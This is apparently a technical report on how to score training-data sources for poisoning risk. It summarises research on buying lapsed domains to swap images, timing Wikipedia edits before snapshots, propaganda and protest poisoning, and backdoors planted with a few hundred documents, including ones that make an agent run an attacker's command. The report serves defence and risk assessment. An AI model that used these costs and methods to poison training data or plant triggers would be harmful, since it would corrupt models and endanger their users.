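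None of this tests the ratings. The researchers mixed the false articles directly into the training data rather than sending them through Common Crawl or another vulnerable part. They measured the damage the articles did once included, but not whether more would get in through the vulnerable parts than through the stable ones. The ratings are based on judgement, some of it doubtful.

Wikipedia is the most important of them. Alber and colleagues rated it stable because its editors are known for policing each other, but they conceded that vandalism of less popular articles may escape notice and that a well-timed edit could get into a copy of the site before anyone removed it. The policing deserves some credit, but anyone can edit most articles without giving a name, and review usually comes after publication. Wikipedia therefore scores 4 on the scale above, safer than an open comment section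 but much less safe than a medical journal.

The rating of Books3 is harder to defend. Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private site where members shared copies of books. Alber and colleagues rated it stable because new members usually needed an invitation and had to keep more positive votes than negative ones. An invitation keeps out casual visitors, but it shows only that an existing member was willing to vouch for the newcomer. Votes are weak evidence too, because few readers would compare a shared copy with the printed book, and an altered paragraph in a long medical text could go unnoticed for years. OpenWebText also relied on users' votes, yet the researchers rated it vulnerable. Books3 should score 4 for write access. It should also score 4 for provenance, because the only evidence that a file matched the publisher's edition was the uploader's word.

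Chat logs from the Ubuntu software community are similarly hard to classify. They count as stable because an organisation moderated the chat, although it was a live conversation among volunteers. If the logs, Wikipedia and Books3 all changed category, the split would be 12 stable parts to 10 vulnerable ones. The share of medical concepts in vulnerable parts would also rise, though probably not by much, since medical papers supply most of the concepts. With only two categories, any misjudgement puts a source in the opposite category. A five-point scale still requires judgement, but an error of one point has less effect.

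### Scores for the six sources

| Source | Provenance | Reason | Write access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open web crawl | 5 | The crawler records addresses, but often nobody knows who wrote the text | 5 | Anyone can post, often for nothing |
| B. Encyclopedia snapshot | 2 | The publisher provides an edit history and a hash, which the team checked | 4 | Anyone can edit, but volunteers review changes |
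| C. Image links from 2021 | 3 | The compilers documented each choice, but supplied no hashes of the images | 4 | A stranger can buy an address that has lapsed |
| D. Fine-tuning examples | 1 | Workers, reviewers and the contractor's office all sign, and the team checks | 3 | Identified workers write, and reviewers check a sample |
| E. User ratings | 4 | Each rating has an account, but users supply their own details | 5 | Anyone can open an account, and nobody reviews the ratings |
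| F. Court opinions | 1 | The courts and the publisher sign, and the team checks | 1 | The publisher's software requires two editors to approve any change |

Source C falls just short of a 5 for write access because an attacker can take over only the addresses that come up for sale, and has to pay for them. But NSA and its partners report that about $1,000 is often enough to buy an effective share of a dataset like this, and that $60 was enough in one case. A team that considers $60 negligible could reasonably score C at 5.

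E doesn't deserve a better score for being the team's own product logs, because the clicks they record come from outside users. NSA and its partners advise handling user feedback to the same security standard as other training data.

D's provenance score of 1 is correct under the test but easy to misread. Signing begins when a worker submits an example, so the signatures identify who submitted it and reveal any later changes, but not whether the worker wrote the answer or copied it from a chatbot.

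## Scoring how often and how predictably a source changes

The third attribute of a source is its rate of change. The number of updates alone can be a misleading measure of risk. A publisher that sends new court opinions every day adds little risk if the team holds each delivery until someone has checked it. A list of image links can add a lot of risk even if nobody has edited it for five years, because the images behind the links may have changed since anyone looked at them.

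The score should depend on whether content can change between its last review and the moment the team copies it, whether outsiders can predict that moment, and how long a bad change survives. Predictability matters more when bad changes are removed quickly, because an attacker whose change lasts only minutes has to make it shortly before the content is copied. If the change stays online for months, the attacker doesn't need to know when the copying happens.

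Frequency is also a poor guide to the expected damage. Suppose two teams each train a new model every month for a year on a public encyclopedia. One downloads a fresh snapshot each month, and the other reuses its January snapshot. An attacker tries to get a false edit into every snapshot and succeeds 1% of the time, and editors always remove the edit before the next one. Both teams can expect the same number of affected models:

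fresh snapshots: 12 snapshots × 1% × 1 model each = 0.12 models

one old snapshot: 1 snapshot × 1% × 12 models = 0.12 models

The first team has about an 11% chance that at least one model is affected. The second has only a 1% chance, but if it happens, all twelve models are affected.

### Fixed links, changing images

The main measurements of this kind of risk date from 2022 and 2023. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Like Source C, such datasets often list web addresses and captions without the images, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. People who use the list later may therefore receive different images from the same addresses than its compilers did. The researchers call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

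The content at a listed URL can change because website owners only lease their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what the address returns, while the list and its captions stay the same.

The researchers looked up every domain in the ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Expired domains had hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each dataset. Only some of those domains were for sale, but at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the large datasets. In LAION-400M that is about 41,000 images.

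Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were vulnerable too. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M's images for under $1,000 on the day it was released. The dataset had taken nearly a year to build, and some of the domains collected earliest had expired in that time.

An attack on an old list works only if people still download its images. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each picture they wanted a model to misread. The model gave their chosen wrong label to 60% of those pictures. In a second test, a filter flagged about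 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsafe. Each test used only ten pictures, so the percentages are rough.

Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw. The researchers replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. The objection is partly fair as a judgement of the paper's novelty, but a team has to score the sources it uses, including any that lack these checks.

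Most decay in old links is not dangerous. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) examined 24 datasets with over 270 million addresses and found more than 20% of the content gone. A missing image leaves the team with less data but cannot poison the model. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024), a blog post about a study of ordinary web pages, distinguishes such dead links from "content drift", in which an address still works but returns something different. By October 2023, 25% of the pages Pew had collected from the previous decade were unreachable. For 9% of the collected pages, the whole domain had stopped working, and strangers could take over only the domains whose names were available to buy.

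Drift is also common. Carlini and colleagues found that about nine months after LAION-400M was released, 183 million of its 408 million images had changed at least slightly. They found no sign of an attack, but a malicious replacement would be hard to notice among so many benign changes.

### What hash checks cost

The direct defence is to publish a hash of every image along with its address. The download software then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. This stops split-view poisoning as long as the hashes are genuine and predate the attack.

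Requiring files to match their original hashes also discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images. When they downloaded the set again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, probably in most cases because a website had resized, cropped or re-encoded them. Perceptual hashes, which ignore small changes, would save many of these images. But they offer little protection, because an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

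After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added hashes of the image contents. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION's maintainers made the hashes for LAION-400M optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three more large link-based datasets came out after the first version of the paper, and none of them included hashes.

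Published hashes help only if the download software checks them. Two older collections of face images already had hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts that researchers examined for each collection could verify them. Hashes are also less useful when they are added late. Nobody had saved the original image files of LAION-400M, so hashes computed from a later download would match whatever the websites were sending by then, including any images an attacker had already substituted.

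NSA and its partners also advise the compilers of such lists to periodically download the images again and remove or flag any that have changed. These checks would eventually reveal that a domain has changed owners, but too late for a team that downloaded its copy between two checks.

### Edits that arrive just before a snapshot

An attacker cannot keep control of a Wikipedia page for long, because editors undo most obvious vandalism quickly. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes, because it does not allow crawlers to copy its live site in bulk. If a bad edit is on the page when Wikipedia copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call an attack timed in this way frontrunning.

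In 2022, English Wikipedia took snapshots starting on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying its articles in a regular order over nearly a day. The researchers found that they could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when a given article would be copied. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of the edits that editors undid had lasted more than an hour. From these two measurements, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot.

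The estimates for 35 other language editions of Wikipedia ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy and the timing of the copying varies less. Developers of non-English models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

These figures are not forecasts, because they leave out Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive addresses. The researchers write that such high rates "are unlikely to ever happen". They also chose the best timing with hindsight. The figures could also be too low in one respect, because the researchers assumed only one attempt per article, though a persistent attacker could try again after each removal. They made no edits themselves and identified removals from the wording of editors' comments, which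 is imperfect in languages whose Wikipedia communities they did not know well.

The information sheet from NSA and its partners repeats the 6.5% estimate without mentioning edit limits or bans, which makes mass poisoning sound easier than it probably is. But the percentage matters less for a risk score than it seems to, because a few hundred documents can be enough for a backdoor. Limits that would stop someone from editing hundreds of thousands of articles might not stop a patient group from editing a few hundred.

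### Waiting before copying

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences that Wikipedia could apply. One is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker has to keep a bad edit in place for the whole period. They put the average time to remove vandalism on the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying took 24 hours, the share of articles protected would be:

1 − (2.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 90%

This assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

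The other defence is to delay the snapshot. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. On the English Wikipedia, editors revert 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would keep most bad edits out of the snapshot. The text would be a day older, but that hardly matters for a model that takes months to develop.

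Both shares include only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they exclude subtle falsehoods that nobody notices. The delay does not remove those falsehoods, and it also works less well on quiet articles and in languages with few moderators.

A more recent count suggests that a day may be too short for many wikis. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) analyzed about 467 million reverted edits across all of the foundation's wikis. Editors had undone 55% of them within 48 hours, but 13% had lasted more than a year. The count covers dictionaries and other projects as well as Wikipedia, and it includes every edit removed by restoring a page to an earlier version, whether or not it was vandalism. It therefore doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it is a reason not to apply that figure to every wiki.

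### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia ended its mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and began publishing a new set of files beside the old ones, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on the foundation's public task tracker. The stated advantage of the new files is greater stability. The page doesn't mention poisoning, random order or a delay.

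Monthly publication gives an attacker half as many chances, but each snapshot remains the newest one for longer. The risk therefore falls by less than half, as with the two teams above.

The new files come with SHA-256 hashes, a current standard type (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). Like any publisher's hashes, the hashes cannot show whether the last edit to an article was honest.

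The timing may have changed as well. Wikimedia Phabricator describes an internal table of current page versions, updated daily, that supplies the data for the new files. The article-by-article timing that Carlini and colleagues measured in 2022 may not apply to this system, and the new timing could be easier or harder to predict. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* recommends the new files, but the foundation has no plan to withdraw the old system's file of current articles, which many projects still use.

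Teams can also hold off on taking new edits themselves. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, attaches a "revert risk" score to each version of an article. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next one. The service also marks articles less than 90 days old that no experienced editor has reviewed. Its *What are Credibility Signals* cautions that these signals are not filters or verdicts on good and bad edits, so each team has to choose its own cut-off. Because the score predicts what editors will revert, it will probably miss the same well-disguised edits that they miss.

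### When the data is frozen

Keeping one old copy of a source and never updating it protects the copy from new tampering but preserves any tampering already in it.

Old copies of a dataset are also hard to correct. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 suspect links when it released a cleaned version of its largest dataset. Anyone who had built a smaller dataset from the original had to compare it with the cleaned version and delete the matching entries. Poisoned records would present the same difficulty, although LAION was removing illegal content and not responding to an attack on a model.

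A frozen source therefore still needs someone to watch for corrections. Before each training run, the team can check whether the publisher has withdrawn or repaired anything since the team made its copy. A good score for rate of change means only that new tampering is unlikely to get in. Evidence of old tampering belongs in the integrity record, which has its own score.

### A scale for rate of change

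| Score | Test |
|---|---|
| 5 | Content can change after its last review, and a bad change can stay in place until the team copies it. |
| 4 | Moderators remove most bad changes, but outsiders can predict when the copying happens and nobody delays it. |
| 3 | Moderators remove most bad changes, and either a delay or unpredictable timing gives them a chance to act first. |
| 2 | New content keeps arriving in batches, and the team holds each batch unchanged until its checks are complete. |
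| 1 | Reviewers approved all the content before its release, nothing new will arrive, and the team checks its full copy against a hash before every run. |

The team should score a source as it was when its content became fixed. Otherwise every source would score 1 as soon as someone saved it to disk, even if an attacker had changed it an hour earlier.

| Source | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Open web crawl | 5 | Pages change at any time, and a planted comment may stay until the crawler arrives |
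| B. Encyclopedia snapshot | 4 | Volunteers remove most vandalism, but the publisher announces its schedule and does not wait before copying |
| C. Image links from 2021 | 5 | Whoever controls an address can change the image until the team downloads it |
| D. Fine-tuning examples | 2 | The contractor sends signed batches, and the team holds each one while it runs its checks |
| E. User ratings | 5 | Ratings arrive all day, and nobody removes false ones before fine-tuning |
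| F. Court opinions | 1 | Two editors approved each opinion, and the archive came in a single delivery |

Unpredictable timing does little to protect Source A. Graf and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit, and still estimated that some planted comments would reach the training data. Such an attacker can post on many pages and wait. The same applies to Source E, where someone with several accounts can submit false ratings every day without knowing when the next round of fine-tuning begins.

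B and F are both fixed copies, but B scores 4 and F scores 1. Two editors had approved every opinion in F before it was copied, whereas an encyclopedia article in B may have been edited only minutes before the publisher copied it. If the team decides the improvement is worth the work, it could lower B's score to 3 by comparing the snapshot with the following month's edit history and undoing any change that editors had since rejected.

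Source C is the easiest to score wrongly because its list of links stays the same while the images behind them can change. The model trains on those images, and a new owner of a lapsed domain can leave a false image in place for as long as they hold the domain. Judged by the list alone, Source C would score a 1, because nobody has edited the list since it was made in 2021 and its hash would still match.

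Downloading every image today would stop further changes, but it would also preserve any replacements made since 2021. C should keep its 5 until the team has checked the downloaded images or found trustworthy hashes from when the compilers made the list.

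## Scoring a source's integrity record

The fourth attribute of a source is its integrity record. A source can have a clean record because nobody has tampered with it or because nobody has checked. The score therefore has to reflect both known incidents and whether anyone has looked for tampering.

### What belongs in the record

For each source, a team should write down:

- Confirmed tampering, with the date, the number of records affected and the way the attacker got in.
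- Failed hash checks, with the cause if anyone found it, since many are innocent.
- Reverted edits. These include honest mistakes and disagreements between editors, so the team should count suspected vandalism separately where it can.
- Account takeovers, with the dates on which the intruder gained and lost control. Everything the account wrote in between is suspect.
- Time to detection. If a bad change survived for three months in a source that publishes monthly, about three snapshots contain it.
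- Quality of repair. A good repair removes every affected record, closes the route the attacker used and reaches the people who hold older copies.

The team should also record searches that found nothing, noting who searched, how much of the source they covered and what their method could have detected.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

Suppose the moderators of an encyclopedia catch 80% of all tampering and report 40 incidents in a year. The two volunteers who run an old forum archive catch 2% and report two incidents. Dividing the reports by the share caught gives an estimate of the true number:

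encyclopedia: 40 ÷ 0.80 = 50 incidents

forum archive: 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100 incidents

The encyclopedia looks twenty times worse than the archive by raw count, even though the archive has twice as much tampering. Wikimedia's wikis would also score very badly on a raw count because their editors have reverted about 467 million edits, but most of that number reflects how closely people watch the wikis.

Scoring by raw incident count would also give suppliers a reason to look less carefully for incidents, or to keep quiet about the ones they find, because each report could lose them business. A team that wants honest reports should therefore count an incident much less heavily if the supplier found it quickly, disclosed it and repaired it than if an outsider discovered it.

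### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a team audits 24 snapshots of a source and finds no tampering. The true rate of tampering could still be above zero, because the clean results could be luck. The team can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

1. Let *p* be the chance that any one snapshot contains tampering. The chance that a snapshot is clean is 1 − *p*.
2. If the snapshots are independent, the chance that all 24 are clean is (1 − *p*)²⁴.
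3. By convention, statisticians stop treating a rate as plausible when it would produce a result like this less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.12.

The 95% upper bound on the tampering rate is therefore about 12% per snapshot. The audits are compatible with any rate from zero to roughly one snapshot in eight.

That result assumes the auditors would have caught every incident. If they catch only one in five, the chance that a snapshot contains tampering and that they find it is 0.2 × *p*. The 24 clean audits limit this combined chance to about 12%, so:

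0.2 × *p* = 0.117, which gives *p* ≈ 0.59

The same clean record is now consistent with tampering in up to 59% of snapshots. If the auditors catch fewer than about 12% of incidents, the record cannot rule out tampering in every snapshot.

More audits lower the upper bound, but slowly. To bring it down to 5%, a team with perfect detection needs 59 clean snapshots, or about five years of monthly ones. A team that catches one incident in five needs 299, or about 25 years, so improving the audit usually helps more than repeating it.

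A team can estimate its detection rate by adding known errors to a private copy and counting how many the auditors find. The estimate will probably be too high, because a real attacker may hide changes better than the team does. It is also doubtful that the audits are independent. If they all use the same method, they will all miss the same kind of tampering, and the team may learn little more from 24 audits than from one.

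### A search for attacks through lapsed domains

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used lapsed domains to replace images in training datasets. They looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images.

The researchers had the original images for Conceptual Captions 3M, so they checked the domains that hosted more than ten images each. One domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more suspicious domains. Both were false alarms, as they still belonged to their original owners, who had let the domain records lapse and re-encoded the images.

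The search of LAION-400M was much less thorough. About 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image, so the researchers examined only a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changes. None looked malicious. If they had picked 3,000 of the 4.2 million at random and recognised every malicious one, the upper bound on the malicious share would be 0.1%, or about 4,200 domains. The search is therefore decent evidence against widespread abuse of the dataset but weak evidence against a single careful attacker.

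### The Pravda network

Planted text that reaches the training data may not change the model, so Graf and colleagues tested its effect on the model in a separate experiment. Reports about the pro-Russian Pravda network often don't distinguish between text reaching the training data and text changing the model.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, cites investigations that counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, inferred that the articles were meant for AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

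Much of the dispute is over whether chatbots learned the propaganda in training or found it in web searches. In the most quoted finding, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated Pravda's narratives in 33% of their responses. But according to the news site Meduza (2025), NewsGuard described the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests search rather than training.

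*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four popular chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered, so the researchers attribute them to these "data voids" rather than to grooming. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

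The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage. About 70% of the answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The Pravda network hardly appears on more ordinary questions. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* describes a NATO-affiliated centre's study of 31,739 answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Only 44 of the 4,531 citations to hostile sources were to Pravda sites. The answers cited the Russian foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik far more often.

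All of these tests used chatbots that can search the web, so they reveal little about training. Alyukov and colleagues make a good case that Pravda has no large effect on everyday answers, but their results cannot show whether any model learned from Pravda pages. Data voids also don't rule out deliberate manipulation, since a propagandist could pick topics that nobody else covers. The researchers considered this and thought it unlikely, because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject.

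*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The group could not test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of them.

It did test older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether the model could supply the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce material from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of the operation's sites.

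The RT result is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. It doesn't show that anyone planted the text for AI models to read, or that a finished chatbot would present the article's claims as true. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

Pravda is probably an attempt at poisoning, and its pages have reached a major archive, but no one has yet demonstrated an effect on a trained model. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which took only 250 documents to plant. Changing what a model says about a war is a different task, because the model is also trained on many other articles about that war.

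A team also has to decide which propaganda counts as tampering. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web data in FineWeb, a large open training dataset. That could bias a model badly, but it belongs in a review of the data's balance, because a state newspaper that publishes under its own name for human readers has not tampered with anything. Pravda belongs in the integrity record because of its apparent aim. Once a team knows Pravda's domains, it can remove them, as the developers of TildeOpen did.

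### Poisoning as protest

Some opponents of AI openly try to spoil training data. Poison Fountain, which launched around the start of 2026, supplies faulty text and code that website owners can pass to AI crawlers. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to a source quoted in a report that Futurism summarised. Other protesters run "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste crawlers' time, but their nonsense can also end up in a dataset.

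In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started from addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 distinct documents of this kind in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest were from two tarpits. They then searched a part of FineWeb containing more than 443 million documents and found one tarpit page. They did not train a model on the material, so its effect is unknown.

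The count depended heavily on where the researchers looked. When they also checked two websites run by the developer of another tarpit, which nobody in their Reddit data had mentioned, they found 4,353 more documents, raising the total almost ninefold. Poison Fountain's output is even harder to count because it writes new text for every request, so a team cannot find it by comparing hashes with a list of known bad documents.

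The movement looks small so far. The 564 documents came from three sites, all owned by the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked did not appear in Common Crawl. A single developer wrote more than half of the posts in Poison Fountain's forum.

Code hosts are another target. A tool called Slopinator packages poisoned code as new projects and uploads them to GitHub. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Poison Fountain's code would pass the filters for an open code collection, but they did not use Slopinator because that would have meant publishing bad code. About 94% of the code passed, compared with 95% of ordinary GitHub files, although a manual audit found errors in two-thirds of the code samples. Uploads like these add new projects without altering established ones, so a team that lists new and established projects separately should record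 the incident only against the new ones.

### A scale for the integrity record

| Score | Test |
|---|---|
| Not examined | Nobody has searched for tampering, or nobody can say what the search covered. |
| 5 | Known bad records are still in the data, or the supplier concealed an incident. |
| 4 | Someone tampered with the source, and nobody has worked out which records the tampering affected. |
| 3 | Searchers found tampering and removed it, but they covered too little to say how much remains. |
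| 2 | Either people watch the whole source and usually repair tampering within days, or a search of part of the source found none. |
| 1 | Audits of the whole source found no tampering, and the auditors know roughly what share they would have caught. |

"Not examined" is a separate mark because any number would be a guess. A 1 would give an unexamined source the best possible score, and a 5 would give it the same score as a source where someone had found tampering. The mark also shows the team that the next step is to examine the source.

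| Source | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Open web crawl | 3 | The team deleted pages from known propaganda and protest sites, but cannot search the whole crawl |
| B. Encyclopedia snapshot | 2 | Vandalism is frequent, but volunteers remove most of it quickly and keep a public history |
| C. Image links from 2021 | 2 | The team checked a sample of the domains and found nothing malicious |
| D. Fine-tuning examples | 1 | The team audited all 24 monthly batches and found no tampering |
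| E. User ratings | 3 | The team found a group of accounts giving false ratings months late, deleted those ratings and does not know of others |
| F. Court opinions | 1 | The team compared every opinion with the court's signed original |

B and C have the same score for very different reasons. B has thousands of known incidents and many people watching it, while C has no known incidents but has been searched only once, and only in part. C's score is less certain, and a single malicious domain outside the sample would change it.

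D's score rests on better evidence but is still uncertain. Before the audits, the team added 20 known errors to a test batch, and the auditors found 18, a detection rate of 90%. At that rate, the 24 clean batches give an upper bound of about 13% on the chance that any one batch is bad. This figure assumes that the contractor's future work will resemble its past work, but an attacker could supply honest examples for two years to earn the same record.

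## Estimating how far each source can change the model

Source D, the fine-tuning contractor, is one of the team's safest sources by its scores so far. But those scores don't include how much a source can influence the model, and D could have more influence than any other source.

Influence, the damage that a successful attack could do, depends on:

- how many altered records an attacker could get into training (the write-access score considered only one)
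- how often training repeats the source
- which stage of training uses it
- how much of the text on a given topic it supplies
- what people will use the finished model for.

For backdoors, a source's percentage share of the training data is a poor guide to how far the source can change the model.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to measure the size of a poisoning attack mostly as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, that is a billion poisoned tokens, so large models seemed hard to attack.

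*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the study behind the "sudo" demonstration, tested that assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

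To measure how far the trigger turned a model's output into gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The amount of clean data made little difference, although the poisoned share varied widely:

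250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

600-million model: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

13-billion model: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

A second experiment resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

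The figure of 250 is not a safety threshold. In fine-tuning tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. The pretraining backdoors were also very simple, and more complex behaviour may take more examples. The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, less than a tenth the size of some open collections.

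The biggest gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic later training. In a small simulation, 100 corrective examples cut the German backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour by showing the model answering German questions in English, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted cannot target it as precisely.

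### What survives later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this in October 2026 by poisoning the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then putting each model through clean versions of the usual later stages: sample conversations, preference comparisons, and practice on tasks with checkable answers. Each model became an agent that types commands on a computer, and the backdoor made it issue a command chosen by the attacker.

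When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the trigger, and the smallest on 13.1%. These figures count a prompt as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. A different kind of trigger, a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

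The researchers tried smaller doses only with the rare string. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose in a matching run. Each figure comes from a single training run, so 1.4% is a rough estimate. Still, planting a backdoor can take far fewer documents than making it last.

Other results suggest that later training weakens most backdoors without reliably removing them. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and that reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that three of their four attacks had a measurable effect after later training. The exception was meant to make the model comply with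 harmful requests, which safety training teaches it to refuse. Their gibberish backdoor survived when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens.

A team can therefore give a pretraining source a lower estimated loss than a fine-tuning source that could plant the same behaviour. It should not reduce the estimate to zero, particularly if the model will act as an agent. An agent that runs a stranger's command could expose everything on its user's computer, which is much more serious than the nuisance of a chatbot writing gibberish.

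### Why a small share is not safe

Wikipedia shows how misleading a percentage can be. An attacker could poison an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Zhang, Rando and colleagues multiplied this by 4.3%, the share they gave for Wikipedia in the data for OLMo, an open language model, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole dataset. Souly and colleagues repeat the figure.

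The 4.3% looks like a misreading. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, the paper that introduced the dataset, list Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks at 4.3 *billion* tokens out of 3,059 billion. That is a share of about 0.14%, which gives a much lower result:

6.5% × 0.14% ≈ 0.009%

The published figure is therefore about thirty times too high. But the risk of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. The same table lists 6.2 million documents for the two projects, and 6.5% of those is about 400,000. Even if Wikipedia's defences stopped 99.9% of malicious edits, about 400 would remain.

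That comparison also has a weakness, because the experiments used gibberish, which Wikipedia's editors would quickly remove from most articles. A better-disguised attack might need a different number of documents. Small size alone still offers little protection, since even a file of 10,000 fine-tuning examples can hold 250 bad ones.

Adding clean data can strengthen a poisoning attack instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared, but the model never did so. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts with the name and still answered in English to prompts without it. They suggest that the model learned to connect German with the name only when the clean examples provided a contrast,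 because every poisoned example contained the name.

The effect disappeared when there were too few poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data weakened it. A source can therefore look harmless when tested alone and become harmful in the full mixture, so a trial that trains a small model on one source at a time could miss the problem.

### Counting what the model reads

The number of records an attacker plants can differ greatly from the number the model sees:

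poisoned examples seen = records planted × share that reaches training × times training repeats them

The middle factor varies most between sources. At the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for public comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages to get 250 documents into training. If a contractor's files go straight into fine-tuning, an attacker who adds 250 bad examples to them could get all 250 into training.

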